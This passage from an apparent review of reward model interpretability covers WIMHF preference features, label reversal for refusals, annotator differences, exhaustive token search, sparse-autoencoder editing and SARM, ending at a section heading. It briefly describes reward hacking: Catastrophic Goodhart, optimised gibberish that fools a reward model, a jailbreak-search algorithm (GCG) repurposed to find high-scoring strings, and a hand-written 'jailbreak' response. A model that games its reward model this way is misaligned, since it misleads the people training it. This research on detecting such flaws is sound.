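Movva and colleagues measured predictive accuracy by AUC ("area under the curve"). AUC is the probability that the model gives A a higher chance of winning in a randomly chosen pair that A won than in one that B won. For example, if the model puts A's chance at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in three pairs that A won, and at 0.5 and 0.3 in two pairs that B won, there are six comparisons. The model gets all of them right except 0.4 against 0.5, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

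Across five datasets, the features had an average AUC of 0.672. A reward model trained on the same data averaged 0.766, which serves as an estimate of the best achievable result, since some choices are too noisy for any model to predict. The averages hide large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | 32 features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over chance |
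|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| hh-rlhf | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, similarly reported that 5 to 10 concepts per dataset accounted for much of what embeddings could predict.

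The features capture nearly everything the reward model learned about the choices in LMArena, but less than a third of what it learned in hh-rlhf. A list of hh-rlhf's strongest features is therefore a poor guide to what a model trained on it will learn. Most of the loss for hh-rlhf occurs before the autoencoder is applied, since even the full embeddings reach only 0.647. This is possibly because the embeddings represent the responses without the prompt, so they can't capture whether an answer suits the question. Adding information about how prompt and response interact raised the figure to 0.674, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

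A second check used explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices. The autoencoder was not given these explanations. For 5,000 pairs, a labelling model checked whether the explanation mentioned any of the pair's four most active features. It found a match for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% when it checked four inactive features chosen at random. In one match, the annotator had chosen a cycling itinerary because the list format made the route easier to follow, and the matching feature was about lists.

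The difference between the two figures is good evidence that the features describe what annotators notice. It is weaker evidence about what they prefer, because the labelling model was told to ignore direction. An explanation that praised a response for discussing AI would count as a match for the feature "does not discuss AI". The 33.3% rate for irrelevant features also shows how easily a short explanation matches a broad description.

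Movva and colleagues then asked three machine learning researchers to rate 47 features that predicted choices. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding the data. Movva and colleagues describe this check as a basic "sniff test".

They also compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI, using the ten strongest features or principles that each method found in each of five datasets. With length held constant, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features were significant predictors of the choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. With both sets in a single regression per dataset, the numbers fell to 34 and 21. The principles did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where 8 principles and 4 features remained significant.

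The principles also missed LMArena voters' preferences for Markdown and for unsafe answers. This may be partly because the method considered too few candidates, since Findeis and colleagues found a preference for numbered lists when they started from 400. Many principles remained significant alongside the features, so using both methods would reveal more than using either alone.

### Opposite preferences in different datasets

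To understand why LMArena voters disliked refusals, Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the highest values for the refusal feature. Typically, one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other complied, and voters almost always chose the one that complied. The average effect of −31 points also includes other kinds of pairs. The feature is active in 16% of pairs, but a labelling model marked only 8.8% as containing an explicit refusal, so many of the others probably involve milder reluctance.

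The win rate was also 14 points lower for responses that avoided sexual content. This effect did not change when the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal, which suggests that voters favoured the sexual content itself as well as punishing refusals.

Each dataset has its own features, so to compare datasets, Movva and colleagues picked a dozen general traits. They had a labelling model decide, for 10,000 pairs from each dataset, which response showed each trait more. Some effects had the same sign in every dataset, but many did not. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be chosen in Reddit and LMArena, but less likely in hh-rlhf. An informal tone strongly helped in LMArena, but had the largest negative effect of any trait in PRISM. A critical stance that emphasised harms helped in Reddit and hurt in Community Alignment.

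These reversals don't necessarily mean that the groups have opposite tastes. The Reddit data consist of people's replies to posts, with upvotes in place of an annotator's choice, so a joke there is a different kind of response from a chatbot's joke in reply to a request for help. Effect sizes are also hard to compare. For PRISM, the researchers used only the best- and worst-rated responses to each message, and for Reddit, only pairs in which one comment had at least twice as many upvotes as the other. Selecting clear-cut pairs tends to make effects look larger.

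### A correlation that looks like a value

In Community Alignment, the response that emphasised sustainability won only about a third of the time, an effect of −34 points. A reader of the feature list could easily conclude that the annotators did not care about the environment.

The pairs suggest another explanation, which is that annotators disliked responses that raised sustainability when the user hadn't asked about it. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response recommended renting or buying second-hand clothes because sustainability should come first. Another wanted help building a website as a beginner, and the rejected response began with the environmental impact of web hosting. In both cases the chosen response just answered the question. The model had been asked for diverse values, and it apparently produced some of that diversity by bringing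 up sustainability unprompted. Movva and colleagues add that 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, which makes general hostility to environmental concerns less likely.

Other results support this reading. The feature for practical suggestions without ethical or systemic critique had an effect of +36 points, so annotators disliked reframing in general. One annotator comparing responses about paella in Barcelona praised one for including locally sourced and sustainable ingredients. Annotators' values may still have played some part, because the effect of sustainability varied with their politics and country.

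The correlation is real, and a reward model can learn it without learning the reason for it. The model might then penalise a discussion of emissions even when the user asked how to reduce them. Checking for this would require pairs in which sustainability is relevant to the question, and WIMHF cannot separate these automatically because its features do not depend on the prompt.

In hh-rlhf, responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 points less often, which raises the same problem. Annotators may only have wanted a useful answer where one was possible, but a model could learn from these labels to sound certain even when it should not.

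### Changing the labels

WIMHF gives every pair a value for each feature, so a developer can find the pairs responsible for an unwanted preference. Movva and colleagues took the LMArena pairs with the highest values for the refusal feature and reversed their labels, so that the refusal became the chosen response. They trained reward models on the original and the altered data and tested them on RewardBench 2, where guessing would get 25% of the safety questions right.

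The reward model trained on the original votes scored 8.9% on safety, far below chance, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. A model trained with 1,000 labels reversed scored 46.2%. Scores on the rest of the test, including mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the measurement uncertainty.

This is stronger evidence than a regression because the researchers changed the data and saw the result change. It shows that a small number of identifiable pairs had a large effect on the reward model. However, the corrected model still failed most of the safety questions, and the researchers did not train a policy. Reversing the labels also removes the unwanted labels and adds 1,000 examples that favor refusing, some of which might teach a model to refuse harmless requests that resemble the dangerous ones.

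The altered dataset also no longer records what voters preferred. Altering it is reasonable if the purpose is to train a safer model, but the developer is then overriding the voters' judgment about what the model should value.

The same 1,000 labels affect public rankings. LMArena ranks models by Elo, a chess rating system closely related to the Bradley–Terry model. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings with those labels reversed, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A 112-point gain would raise a model's expected win rate against a previously equal-rated model from 50% to about 66%.

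### How far annotators differ

An average effect can also hide disagreement between annotators. Community Alignment records who made each choice, and many annotators judged enough pairs for Movva and colleagues to estimate each person's preferences separately. They assumed that a feature's coefficient varies between annotators according to a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation τ, so a large τ means that annotators differ widely on that feature.

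Annotators varied most in their preference for prose over lists (β = −0.37, τ = 0.42). If response A is more prose-like than response B by one standard deviation of the feature, and the pair is otherwise balanced, the average annotator chooses A 41% of the time. An annotator whose preference for prose is one standard deviation (τ) above average chooses A 51% of the time, and an annotator one standard deviation below average chooses it 31% of the time. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose, although it is the least popular feature in the dataset as a whole. By the same calculation, about 10% of annotators favour responses that emphasise sustainability (β = −0.28, τ = 0.22).

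The ranking of features by τ was fairly stable. When the researchers randomly split the annotators into two halves, the rankings from each half had a correlation of 0.77. Annotators' taste for prose varied with their age, education and gender.

These estimates could help a developer adapt a model to each user. Movva and colleagues argue for limiting this to features such as formatting, because adapting a model to users' politics could create echo chambers. They gave each annotator a personal coefficient for prose, learned from up to 16 of that person's conversations, and left everything else the same for everyone. This improved predictions of the person's other choices, but raised AUC by at most about 1.1%. When they had only a few conversations to learn from, choosing pairs that differed strongly in their use of lists worked better than choosing pairs at random.

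### Starting from reasons and letting people correct them

WIMHF first looks for differences between responses, then tests whether they matter. Many differences between two options could never be anyone's reason for choosing. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Brown's small classes are a likely reason and its earlier place in the alphabet is not, but a standard preference model has no way to separate plausible reasons from implausible ones. The paper's method limits the preference model to differences that a language model would generate as reasons.

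It works in five stages:

1. It samples 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. A language model writes five reasons for choosing each option.
3. The language model groups the reasons into themes and condenses these into 10 or 15 dimensions. Each has a name and a description of its low and high ends, such as "Public" and "Private" for privacy in moral dilemmas.
4. For each dimension, the language model compares many pairs of options, and a Bradley–Terry model turns its verdicts into a score for every option.
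5. A regression finds the direction in the embedding space that best predicts these scores.

None of the stages uses human choices. The result is a short list of named directions, and the method can then describe the difference between any two options as a list of 10 or 15 numbers, u. To learn what a particular person prefers, it finds the weights θ that minimise

−Σ log sigmoid(θ·u) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²,

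where the sum covers the person's choices and u is the chosen option minus the rejected one. The first term fits the choices and the second keeps the weights small. The third pulls the weights towards θ̄, which summarises what the person has said about their own preferences.

The researchers obtain θ̄ by showing people what the model would infer from each choice. Someone who picks a quiet drama over a thriller might see the statement "You aren't into action intensity". In one version, the person can accept or remove the statement, and in another they can change it to any of five levels, from "prefer to skip" to "love". The researchers then average the responses for each dimension and rescale the averages to match the weights inferred from choices.

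Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method in two preregistered experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 people choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. One group only chose, and for them the researchers compared the ten named dimensions with ten random directions. The other two groups also corrected the model's inferences, and for them the comparison was between the named dimensions with and without these corrections. The table shows the change in accuracy on choices that the model had not seen, in percentage points. The "tuned" column uses settings selected on other participants' data, and the "live" column uses the settings that were running during the experiment:

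| Experiment | What was added | Tuned | Live | Preference for the new summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas | Named dimensions | +8.1 | +7.3 | – |
| Dilemmas | Accepting or removing inferences | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas | Choosing among five levels | +2.3 | +1.1* | +0.64 |
| Films | Named dimensions | +6.8 | +4.6 | – |
| Films | Accepting or removing inferences | −0.7* | +0.1* | +1.07 |
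| Films | Choosing among five levels | +2.6 | +0.5* | +1.37 |

An asterisk marks a change in accuracy that was not statistically significant. The last column comes from a six-point scale on which participants compared two summaries of their preferences. Positive numbers indicate a preference for the summary that used their corrections.

The named dimensions clearly helped, but random directions are an easy baseline to beat, because ten of them in a 4,096-dimensional space contain little useful information. Compared with the ten directions that PCA selected, which are a harder baseline, the named dimensions predicted choices better for dilemmas and about equally well for films. So making the dimensions readable did not reduce accuracy, and for dilemmas it seems to have improved it.

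The evidence for the corrections is more mixed. They helped less as the model received more choices. In every group, participants preferred the summaries that used their corrections, more strongly for films than for dilemmas. But those summaries were made with the live settings, under which the corrections did not measurably improve accuracy for films. People may have liked seeing their own statements repeated, so their approval is poor evidence that a summary predicts their choices.

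Accuracy at predicting votes isn't a perfect standard either. Someone who regularly votes for longer answers might sincerely reject the statement that they value length. Removing that statement from the model could make it worse at predicting their votes but bring it closer to what they want, and a test on further votes would count this as a failure.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also derived dimensions for wines and for language models' responses, but did not test these with people. For responses, 15 dimensions captured only 6% of the variation in the embeddings, compared with 15% to 17% for the other three domains. The top 15 PCA directions would have captured about 43%. The response dimensions also overlapped more than those in the other domains; for example, they included both "actionability" and "practicality".

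The 6% figure describes variation among options drawn at random from the whole collection, not the share of people's choices that the dimensions explain. For responses, that variation may include differences in subject, such as between an answer about travel and one about cooking. Two responses to the same prompt seldom differ that much in subject, and a small part of the variation could still account for most choices. The list of dimensions includes sustainability and structure, which were among the strongest features in Community Alignment. It has no dimension for refusing a request, the strongest feature in LMArena, though the responses the method started from may have contained few refusals.

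## Finding the responses a reward model scores highest and lowest

The methods so far start from responses that someone has already collected, written or edited. But a reward model can score any text, so a researcher can also search all possible responses for the ones it scores highest and lowest. There are far too many long responses to try, so *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) limits the search to responses of a single token.

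### Scoring every one-word answer

A language model reads and writes text using a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which include English words, parts of words, words in other languages, emoji and fragments of computer code. Llama 3 models have about 128,000 tokens and Gemma models about 256,000. Researchers gave a reward model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer, and sorted the tokens by score. They call this method exhaustive token search.

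Because the search covers every token, the first and last tokens on the list are certain to be the reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers to that prompt. The researcher needs only a prompt, not a dataset or a list of traits. The guarantee doesn't extend to longer answers, because Gemma's vocabulary allows about 65 billion answers of just two tokens, too many to try them all in practice.

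Christian and colleagues applied the method to ten open reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Each was built on a Gemma 2 or Llama 3 model and had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Their rankings of the tokens were all positively correlated but differed substantially, even between two models from the same developer:

| Reward model | Among the highest-scoring answers | Among the lowest-scoring answers |
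|---|---|---|
| Gemma-based, 2 billion parameters | "love", "felicity", "sonder", "wonder", "hope" | Words for violence and sexual assault, slurs, profanity |
| Llama-based, 3 billion parameters | "freedom", "love", "life", "connection", "imagination" | Fragments of code, some words for groups of people |

("Sonder" is a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.)

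Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness affected the first model more, while training for helpfulness affected the second more. But *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a follow-up by largely the same researchers, reports that the developer used the same preference data for both, so the base models are a more likely source of the difference.

Rankings can also exaggerate small differences in score. The Llama-based model gave "freedom" 3.36 and "LOVE" 3.25, and under the Bradley–Terry formula that gap of 0.11 corresponds to only a 53% probability that "freedom" is preferred. The same model gave lowercase "love" 2.28, so capitalizing the word changed its score by 0.97, far more than the gap between "freedom" and "LOVE". The top of the list is therefore not good evidence that this model rewards the idea of freedom more than the idea of love.

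### The wording of the question

In all ten models, most tokens received low scores and a few scored far above the rest, partly because few tokens are sensible answers to the question. To compare real words, Christian and colleagues used AFINN-111, a list of words whose emotional tone experts rated from −5 to +5. In eight of the ten models, a one-point difference in tone changed the model's score more among positive words than among negative ones.

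The pattern tended to reverse when the researchers asked for "the worst thing ever". Negative words scored higher, and on average the models distinguished more finely among them, although only five of the ten models showed this effect individually. Christian and colleagues compare it to framing effects in people. In a classic experiment, people choosing between two holidays tended to pick the one with more striking advantages and disadvantages both when asked which they preferred and when asked which they would cancel.

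A simpler explanation for the reward models' behaviour is that positive words are all poor answers to a question about the worst thing, so there is little reason for their scores to differ.

Annotators normally say which response is better, and Christian and colleagues worry that this makes reward models less sensitive to the difference between a bad response and a dangerous one. They did not test this. Doing so would require training one reward model on answers to "which is better?" and another on answers to "which is worse?".

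The scores for the "best" question were not simply the reverse of those for the "worst" question. In several models, noncommittal answers such as "depends", "subjective" and "disputed" scored well on both questions. A high score for "depends" does not measure how good or bad anything is, and probably reflects a preference for caution when a question has no correct answer.

### Common words

The reward models also tended to give higher scores to common words. Christian and colleagues compared each word's score with its frequency in English, first on its own and then with the word's emotional tone held constant. These are the numbers of models, out of ten, in which more common words scored significantly higher:

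| Question | Frequency alone | With emotional tone held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

They liken this to the "mere-exposure effect", in which people come to like things they have seen often. The evidence is strongest for the "worst" question. For "best", the effect mostly disappears in the second column, which suggests that common words scored well on that question largely because they tend to be positive.

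A remaining preference for common words would still be undesirable, because a reward model is supposed to judge quality and the policy already favours common words. Christian and colleagues suspect that this preference comes from the base model and may contribute to the blandness of many assistants' answers.

### Words that name groups of people

The most troubling result is that the models gave very low scores to some ordinary words for groups of people. The Llama-based model in the first table gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score, below every slur in its vocabulary. The Gemma-based model ranked words for Black people near the bottom of its list, along with words for violent crimes.

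Christian and colleagues think the reward models learned this from the contexts in which these words appear. If a group's name appears mostly in hateful or unsafe responses, and annotators reject those responses, a reward model can learn to penalise the name itself. Hate-speech detectors have similarly flagged harmless sentences that contain words such as "Muslim". The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't check how often these names appear in rejected responses, and they note that developers document their training data poorly.

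A low score for a group's name could mean that the reward model has learned to treat the group as bad, or only that it penalises mentioning the group. If it treats the group as bad, the name should score well as an answer to the question about the worst thing ever. Christian and colleagues added each token's scores for "best" and "worst" and listed the tokens with the lowest totals. For the Gemma-based model, most of the bottom twenty were names of groups, including "Jews", "Africans" and "Asians" but also "Whites" and "Germans". These names scored poorly as answers to both questions, which fits a penalty for mentioning groups better than the model having learned to treat particular groups as bad.

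Another model, ArmoRM, placed both "Democrats" and "Republicans" among its twenty lowest answers to the "greatest" question, which also looks like avoidance of contentious subjects. Some of this avoidance is reasonable, since naming any ethnic group as the greatest or worst thing ever would be a bad answer. But the penalty may carry over to responses in which mentioning a group is appropriate, so that a policy learns to avoid the subject. Christian and colleagues call this "linguistic erasure", but one-word answers cannot show whether it happens.

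Some low scores may depend more on an answer's language than on its meaning. One Llama-based model's lowest-scoring answers included the ordinary Persian words for "September" and "countries". *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that two of the other nine models favoured English, and attributed this to their base models having learned mainly from English text.

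Later work found a different demographic bias with full-length responses. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) took prompts that mentioned a person's race or gender and changed only that detail. A newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, tended to score the same response higher when the prompt described a white or male person. This difference would be a harmless prompt offset if it were the same for every response. The reward model also gave higher scores to responses tailored to the version of the prompt it was scoring, which rewards a policy for answering people differently according to their race or gender. The paper identifies this second pattern as the one that affects training.

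### Comparison with human rankings

To find where the reward models differ from people, Christian and colleagues compared the models' scores with human judgments that had not been used to train them. The judgments came from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items from Wikipedia and asks, "Which do you rank higher?" Its 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million comparisons among 7,530 items. The researchers gave the reward models a similar question, "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?", and had them score each item as the answer.

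Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29, which without ties would mean agreement on about 64% of pairs. Between two reward models, the average was 0.55, or about 78% of pairs. The models' rankings were therefore closer to one another than to that of the site's users, but they still differed too often for developers to treat the models as interchangeable. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, while one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

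Some of the differences between people and models were very large:

| Item | Rank among users | Average rank among models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Gravity | 7 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Sex | 70 | 2,023 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

Users favoured nature and technology, while the models favoured feelings and ideals such as hope and happiness. Christian and colleagues suggest that the models may lack something that people learn from physical experience. But the users may have understood the question differently. Someone who ranks gravity above nearly everything else is probably thinking about its importance, while "greatest" suggests something good or admirable. The users were also volunteers, saw pictures and were probably not representative of the wider population.

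The gaps for sex and for Black people are harder to explain in this way. "Sex" and "Human sexual activity" mean almost the same thing and have similar ranks among users, but their average ranks among the models are almost 3,900 places apart. The models' scores seem to depend on the wording as well as the subject. For "Black people", the difference in task matters, because users ranked items while the reward models scored an assistant's reply, and a reply can be inappropriate even if the scorer doesn't object to its subject. In a fairer comparison, people would judge the same replies.

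Agreement was lowest for the items that users liked least. Tau was 0.19 among the users' top 100 items and 0.08, close to chance, among their bottom 100. The users ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the models ranked it substantially higher. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the models distinguish poorly between bad answers to a positive question.

### Searching for longer answers

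To search for longer answers, Christian and colleagues adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that other researchers had developed to find jailbreak prompts. It starts with a string of a fixed length, such as "x x x". The gradient of the score indicates which replacements for each token are promising. The algorithm tries some of them, keeps a good one and repeats. It checks only a small fraction of the possible strings, so it may miss the true best or worst answer. In these searches, the result also depended on the starting string.

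For the Gemma-based model with 2 billion parameters, the highest-scoring short answers found for "the greatest thing ever" were "\*\* LIFE." (9.4) and "\*\* LOVE \*\*" (9.0). In the one-token search, "LOVE" alone scored about 4.6. The asterisks mark bold text, so much of the increase may come from formatting.

When the researchers dropped the request for one word and searched for answers of up to a few dozen tokens, the highest-scoring results were no longer grammatical. One combined "authentic Love" with a cheerful greeting and scored 9.7. The highest-scoring answers about the worst thing ever mostly described the question as subjective or debated, and they scored about 7.6, compared with 4.6 for the highest-scoring short answer, which contained "regret". The lowest-scoring strings for both questions were mostly code fragments. In the searches for short answers, "Jews" also appeared in some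 of the lowest-scoring strings for both the greatest and the worst thing, as it had in the one-token results.

The follow-up paper cites these searches as preliminary evidence that the findings apply to longer text. It also extends the original three questions to 54 variations and reports consistent results. This is good evidence that the results did not depend on one odd question, but all 54 variations still ask for a single word. The searches for longer text used only one model, and the researchers did not repeat their tests of framing or their comparison with human rankings on longer answers.

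As answers get longer, the highest-scoring ones may also reveal less about values and more about flaws in the reward model. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that a top-ranked reward model scored optimised gibberish far above good answers from GPT-5, although it gave random tokens low scores.

### From extreme scores to a policy's behaviour

Preference datasets consist mostly of full replies, so one-word answers are unusual in them, and code fragments in reply to a question about the greatest thing ever are more unusual still. The top of the ranking is still easy to interpret, because words such as "love" and "freedom" are natural answers and the models evidently score them as such. The bottom is harder to interpret. Annotators have probably never had to choose between a slur and a piece of broken code, so the order of the two depends on how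 the network generalises rather than on the annotators' preferences.

A policy trained on the reward model may also never produce the extreme answers. In the derivation of DPO, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Suppose the reference model answers "love" 20% of the time and "sonder" once in ten million times, and the reward model scores "sonder" one point higher. With β = 0.1, training makes "sonder" about 22,000 times more likely relative to "love", but "love" is still about 90 times more likely than "sonder". With β = 0.05, "sonder" would become about 240 times more likely than "love". The effect of an extreme score therefore depends on the reference model and on β, and the ranking includes neither.

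In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for token sequences that a real reward model scores highly, then calculated the effect of using the best one in 1% of answers. The policy's KL divergence from its reference would have been 13.35, while by their formula its average score would have risen by only about 0.02. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the penalty would be about 1.3 points, so training would not favor using that sequence.

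Kwa and colleagues prove that this protection can fail if extremely high scores are common enough. A policy can then raise its average score without limit while staying arbitrarily close to the reference, by giving extremely high-scoring answers so rarely that the penalty is tiny. The reward models they tested did not appear to produce such scores often enough for this to happen, but they warn that future ones might.

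Low scores can also affect a policy, but only for answers that the reference model would otherwise give. A penalty on code fragments changes almost nothing in a conversation about the greatest thing ever, because the model would not have replied with one anyway. But a penalty on the name of an ethnic group could matter in an answer about history or discrimination, where the name belongs. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish how the scores interact with the base model and the KL penalty during training. Editing full-length responses to add or remove a group's name would be a better test of the penalty on names, because policies write that kind of text.

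## Looking inside a reward model

The methods so far mostly treat a reward model as a closed box that turns text into a score. When a reward model is openly available, researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers the network computes in producing the score. Ideally, this would show what the score depends on, including properties nobody thought to test.

### The score as a sum

In one respect a reward model is easier to examine than a language model. Both end with a long list of numbers, the final activation vector h, which has 4,096 entries in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A language model converts h into a separate score for each of the 128,000 or so tokens in its vocabulary. A reward model multiplies each entry of h by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

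r = w·h + b.

The weight vector w is the same for every text, and the constant b cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two responses.

If h is a sum of features, the score divides in the same way. Suppose h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃, where each d is the fixed direction that represents a feature and each f is the feature's value for a particular response. Then

r = f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + f₃(w·d₃) + b.

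For the two answers about red wine on a carpet, with b = 0, the calculation might look like this:

| Feature | Weight (w·d) | Value in A | Contribution to A | Value in B | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered list | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Practical advice | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Hedging | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Total | | | 1.5 | | 0.5 |

The list accounts for 0.8 of the one-point difference and hedging for the other 0.2. Practical advice contributes the most to each score but nothing to the difference.

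The contributions add up exactly to the score, but a feature's contribution may differ from its causal effect, because features affect one another in the long computation that produces h. If the network treats a list as a sign of practical advice, turning A's list into a paragraph might also lower the value for advice from 2.0 to 1.2, and the score would fall by 1.2 instead of 0.8. If the network also recognises lists by words such as "next", the list value might fall only to 1.5, and the score would fall by 0.2. Finding the actual effect requires making a change and computing the score again.

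### Removing features and writing text to trigger them

Sparse autoencoders can supply the features. WIMHF applies one to embeddings from a separate model, so its features describe how responses differ. Applying one to a reward model's own activations gives features that describe what the reward model represents.

The hand-written "jailbreak" response mentioned earlier came from an early experiment of this kind, on an open reward model with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained autoencoders on six of its layers, each with about 32,000 features. Removing every feature in turn would have taken too long, so they began with attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a change from the slope of the score:

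estimated effect = change in the activation × slope of the score with respect to that activation.

One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all features. The estimate is exact only if the score changes linearly, so the researchers used it to pick 300 candidates and then removed those one at a time.

One feature was active on the word "know" in "I don't know", and removing it raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features lowered the score for web addresses or raised it for thanks and admissions of error. The researchers also tested features by writing text to trigger them. For example, adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. But removing the relevant features usually undid only part of the change in score, and text based on features for films and famous people did not have the expected effect.

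The penalty on web addresses plausibly comes from the labels. In the training portion of hh-rlhf, "https://" appears only in the chosen response in 199 pairs and only in the rejected response in 940.

### Switching off the features for formatting

*SteerRM* uses features to correct a reward model without retraining it. The method starts with 500 pairs of responses that have the same words, one with Markdown and one without. It selects the ten features that respond most strongly and consistently to the formatting, sets them to zero and rebuilds the activations with the decoder.

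In six reward models built on Llama 3.1, this raised accuracy on RM-Bench by an average of 7.3 percentage points when the wrong answer had more formatting. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points when the correct answer had more formatting and by 1.0 point when formatting was equal. Overall accuracy therefore hardly changed, as expected from removing a shortcut that helps as often as it hurts. The gap between the easiest and hardest pairs narrowed from about 42 points to about 30, so much of the preference for elaborate answers remained. Some of this remaining preference may be for longer answers, since the ten features were not chosen to capture length.

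A cruder edit, which subtracted the average difference between activations on formatted and plain text, did far worse. Overall accuracy fell from about 70% to between 48% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. After the edit, one model was right on only 21% of the pairs in which the correct answer had more formatting, but on 82% of those in which the wrong answer had more. The edit therefore seems to have reversed the model's preference for formatting instead of removing it.

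The researchers also took the ten features from one reward model and switched them off in the others. In Tulu, one of these models, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on the hardest pairs but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on the easiest. Switching off the features selected for Tulu itself had changed these figures much less, to 44.2% and 86.4%. The reward models share a base model and apparently represent formatting in similar ways, but their scores depend on it to different degrees. Finding a feature in a reward model therefore does not show how it affects the model's scores.

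*SteerRM* relies on autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the base model. These rebuilt the reward models' activations well in the first ten layers, but the errors grew by orders of magnitude in later layers, probably because preference training had changed those layers more. Even in the first ten layers, replacing the activations with the rebuilt ones changed scores by roughly 0.65 to 1.14 points. If this change affected only one response in an evenly matched pair, it would move the predicted probability from 50% to between 66% and 76%.

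The review *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) warns that an autoencoder's dictionary of features may also lack the concept a researcher is looking for. *BiasReducer* (2026) notes that existing methods of editing reward models correct only a bias that someone has specified in advance.

### Building the autoencoder into the reward model

When an autoencoder rebuilds h imperfectly, part of the score remains unexplained:

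w·h = f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + w·e,

where e is the error. Ordinary training makes e small overall, but even a small error can matter if it points in the direction of w. *IR³* (2026) therefore adds a term to the autoencoder's loss that penalises errors in this direction.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, remove the unexplained part altogether. Their design, SARM, keeps the lower half of a Llama 3 model and replaces the upper half with the encoder of a sparse autoencoder. The score is then a weighted sum of the features:

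r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … .

They first trained the autoencoder on about a billion tokens of general text, using only the activations at the last token of each sentence because they wanted features that describe whole sentences. They then froze the encoder and trained the lower layers and the weights on a preference dataset. The largest version has about 65,000 features, of which 192 are active for any one response. Because no further computation follows the weighted sum, setting a feature to zero removes exactly that feature's contribution from the score.

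GPT-4o named the features from passages that activated them. Here are four of them:

| Name | Weight | One of the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 | Says that an approach makes a program easier to maintain |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 | Invites the user to ask further questions |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 | Tells a joke about an American, a Briton and a German in a bar |
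| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 | Describes services that steal credit card details |

The signs of the weights look reassuring, but some of the feature names are doubtful. One passage for the feature named after ethics is an invitation to ask further questions, which has nothing to do with ethics. Another proposes discussing equality "instead", which sounds like the end of a refusal. If the feature actually responds to polite closing remarks, its positive weight means something quite different. The passage about maintaining a program also appears as an example for another feature, "general advice". *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns that a description can predict when a feature is active and still fit unrelated features. It recommends testing descriptions on new examples and against similar features.

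To test whether they could control the score by changing the weights, Zhang, Shi and colleagues multiplied the weight of the feature most closely associated with safety by a constant. Scores rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts and hardly changed for other responses, including the rejected responses to the same prompts. This is good evidence that the feature distinguishes safe responses from unsafe ones, even if "safety" is not the best label for it. However, a shift in scores does not show how many more pairs the edited model ranks correctly.

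The design did not reduce accuracy. The largest SARM model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a well-known Skywork reward model nearly twice its size, although it did slightly worse on safety (91.3 against 94.2). Replacing the trained encoder with a random one lowered the overall score to 68.4, so the trained features seem to help. But SARM explains only its own scores. If a developer trained a SARM model to understand an existing reward model, the two might learn different preferences from the same data.

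### Layers, attribution and patching

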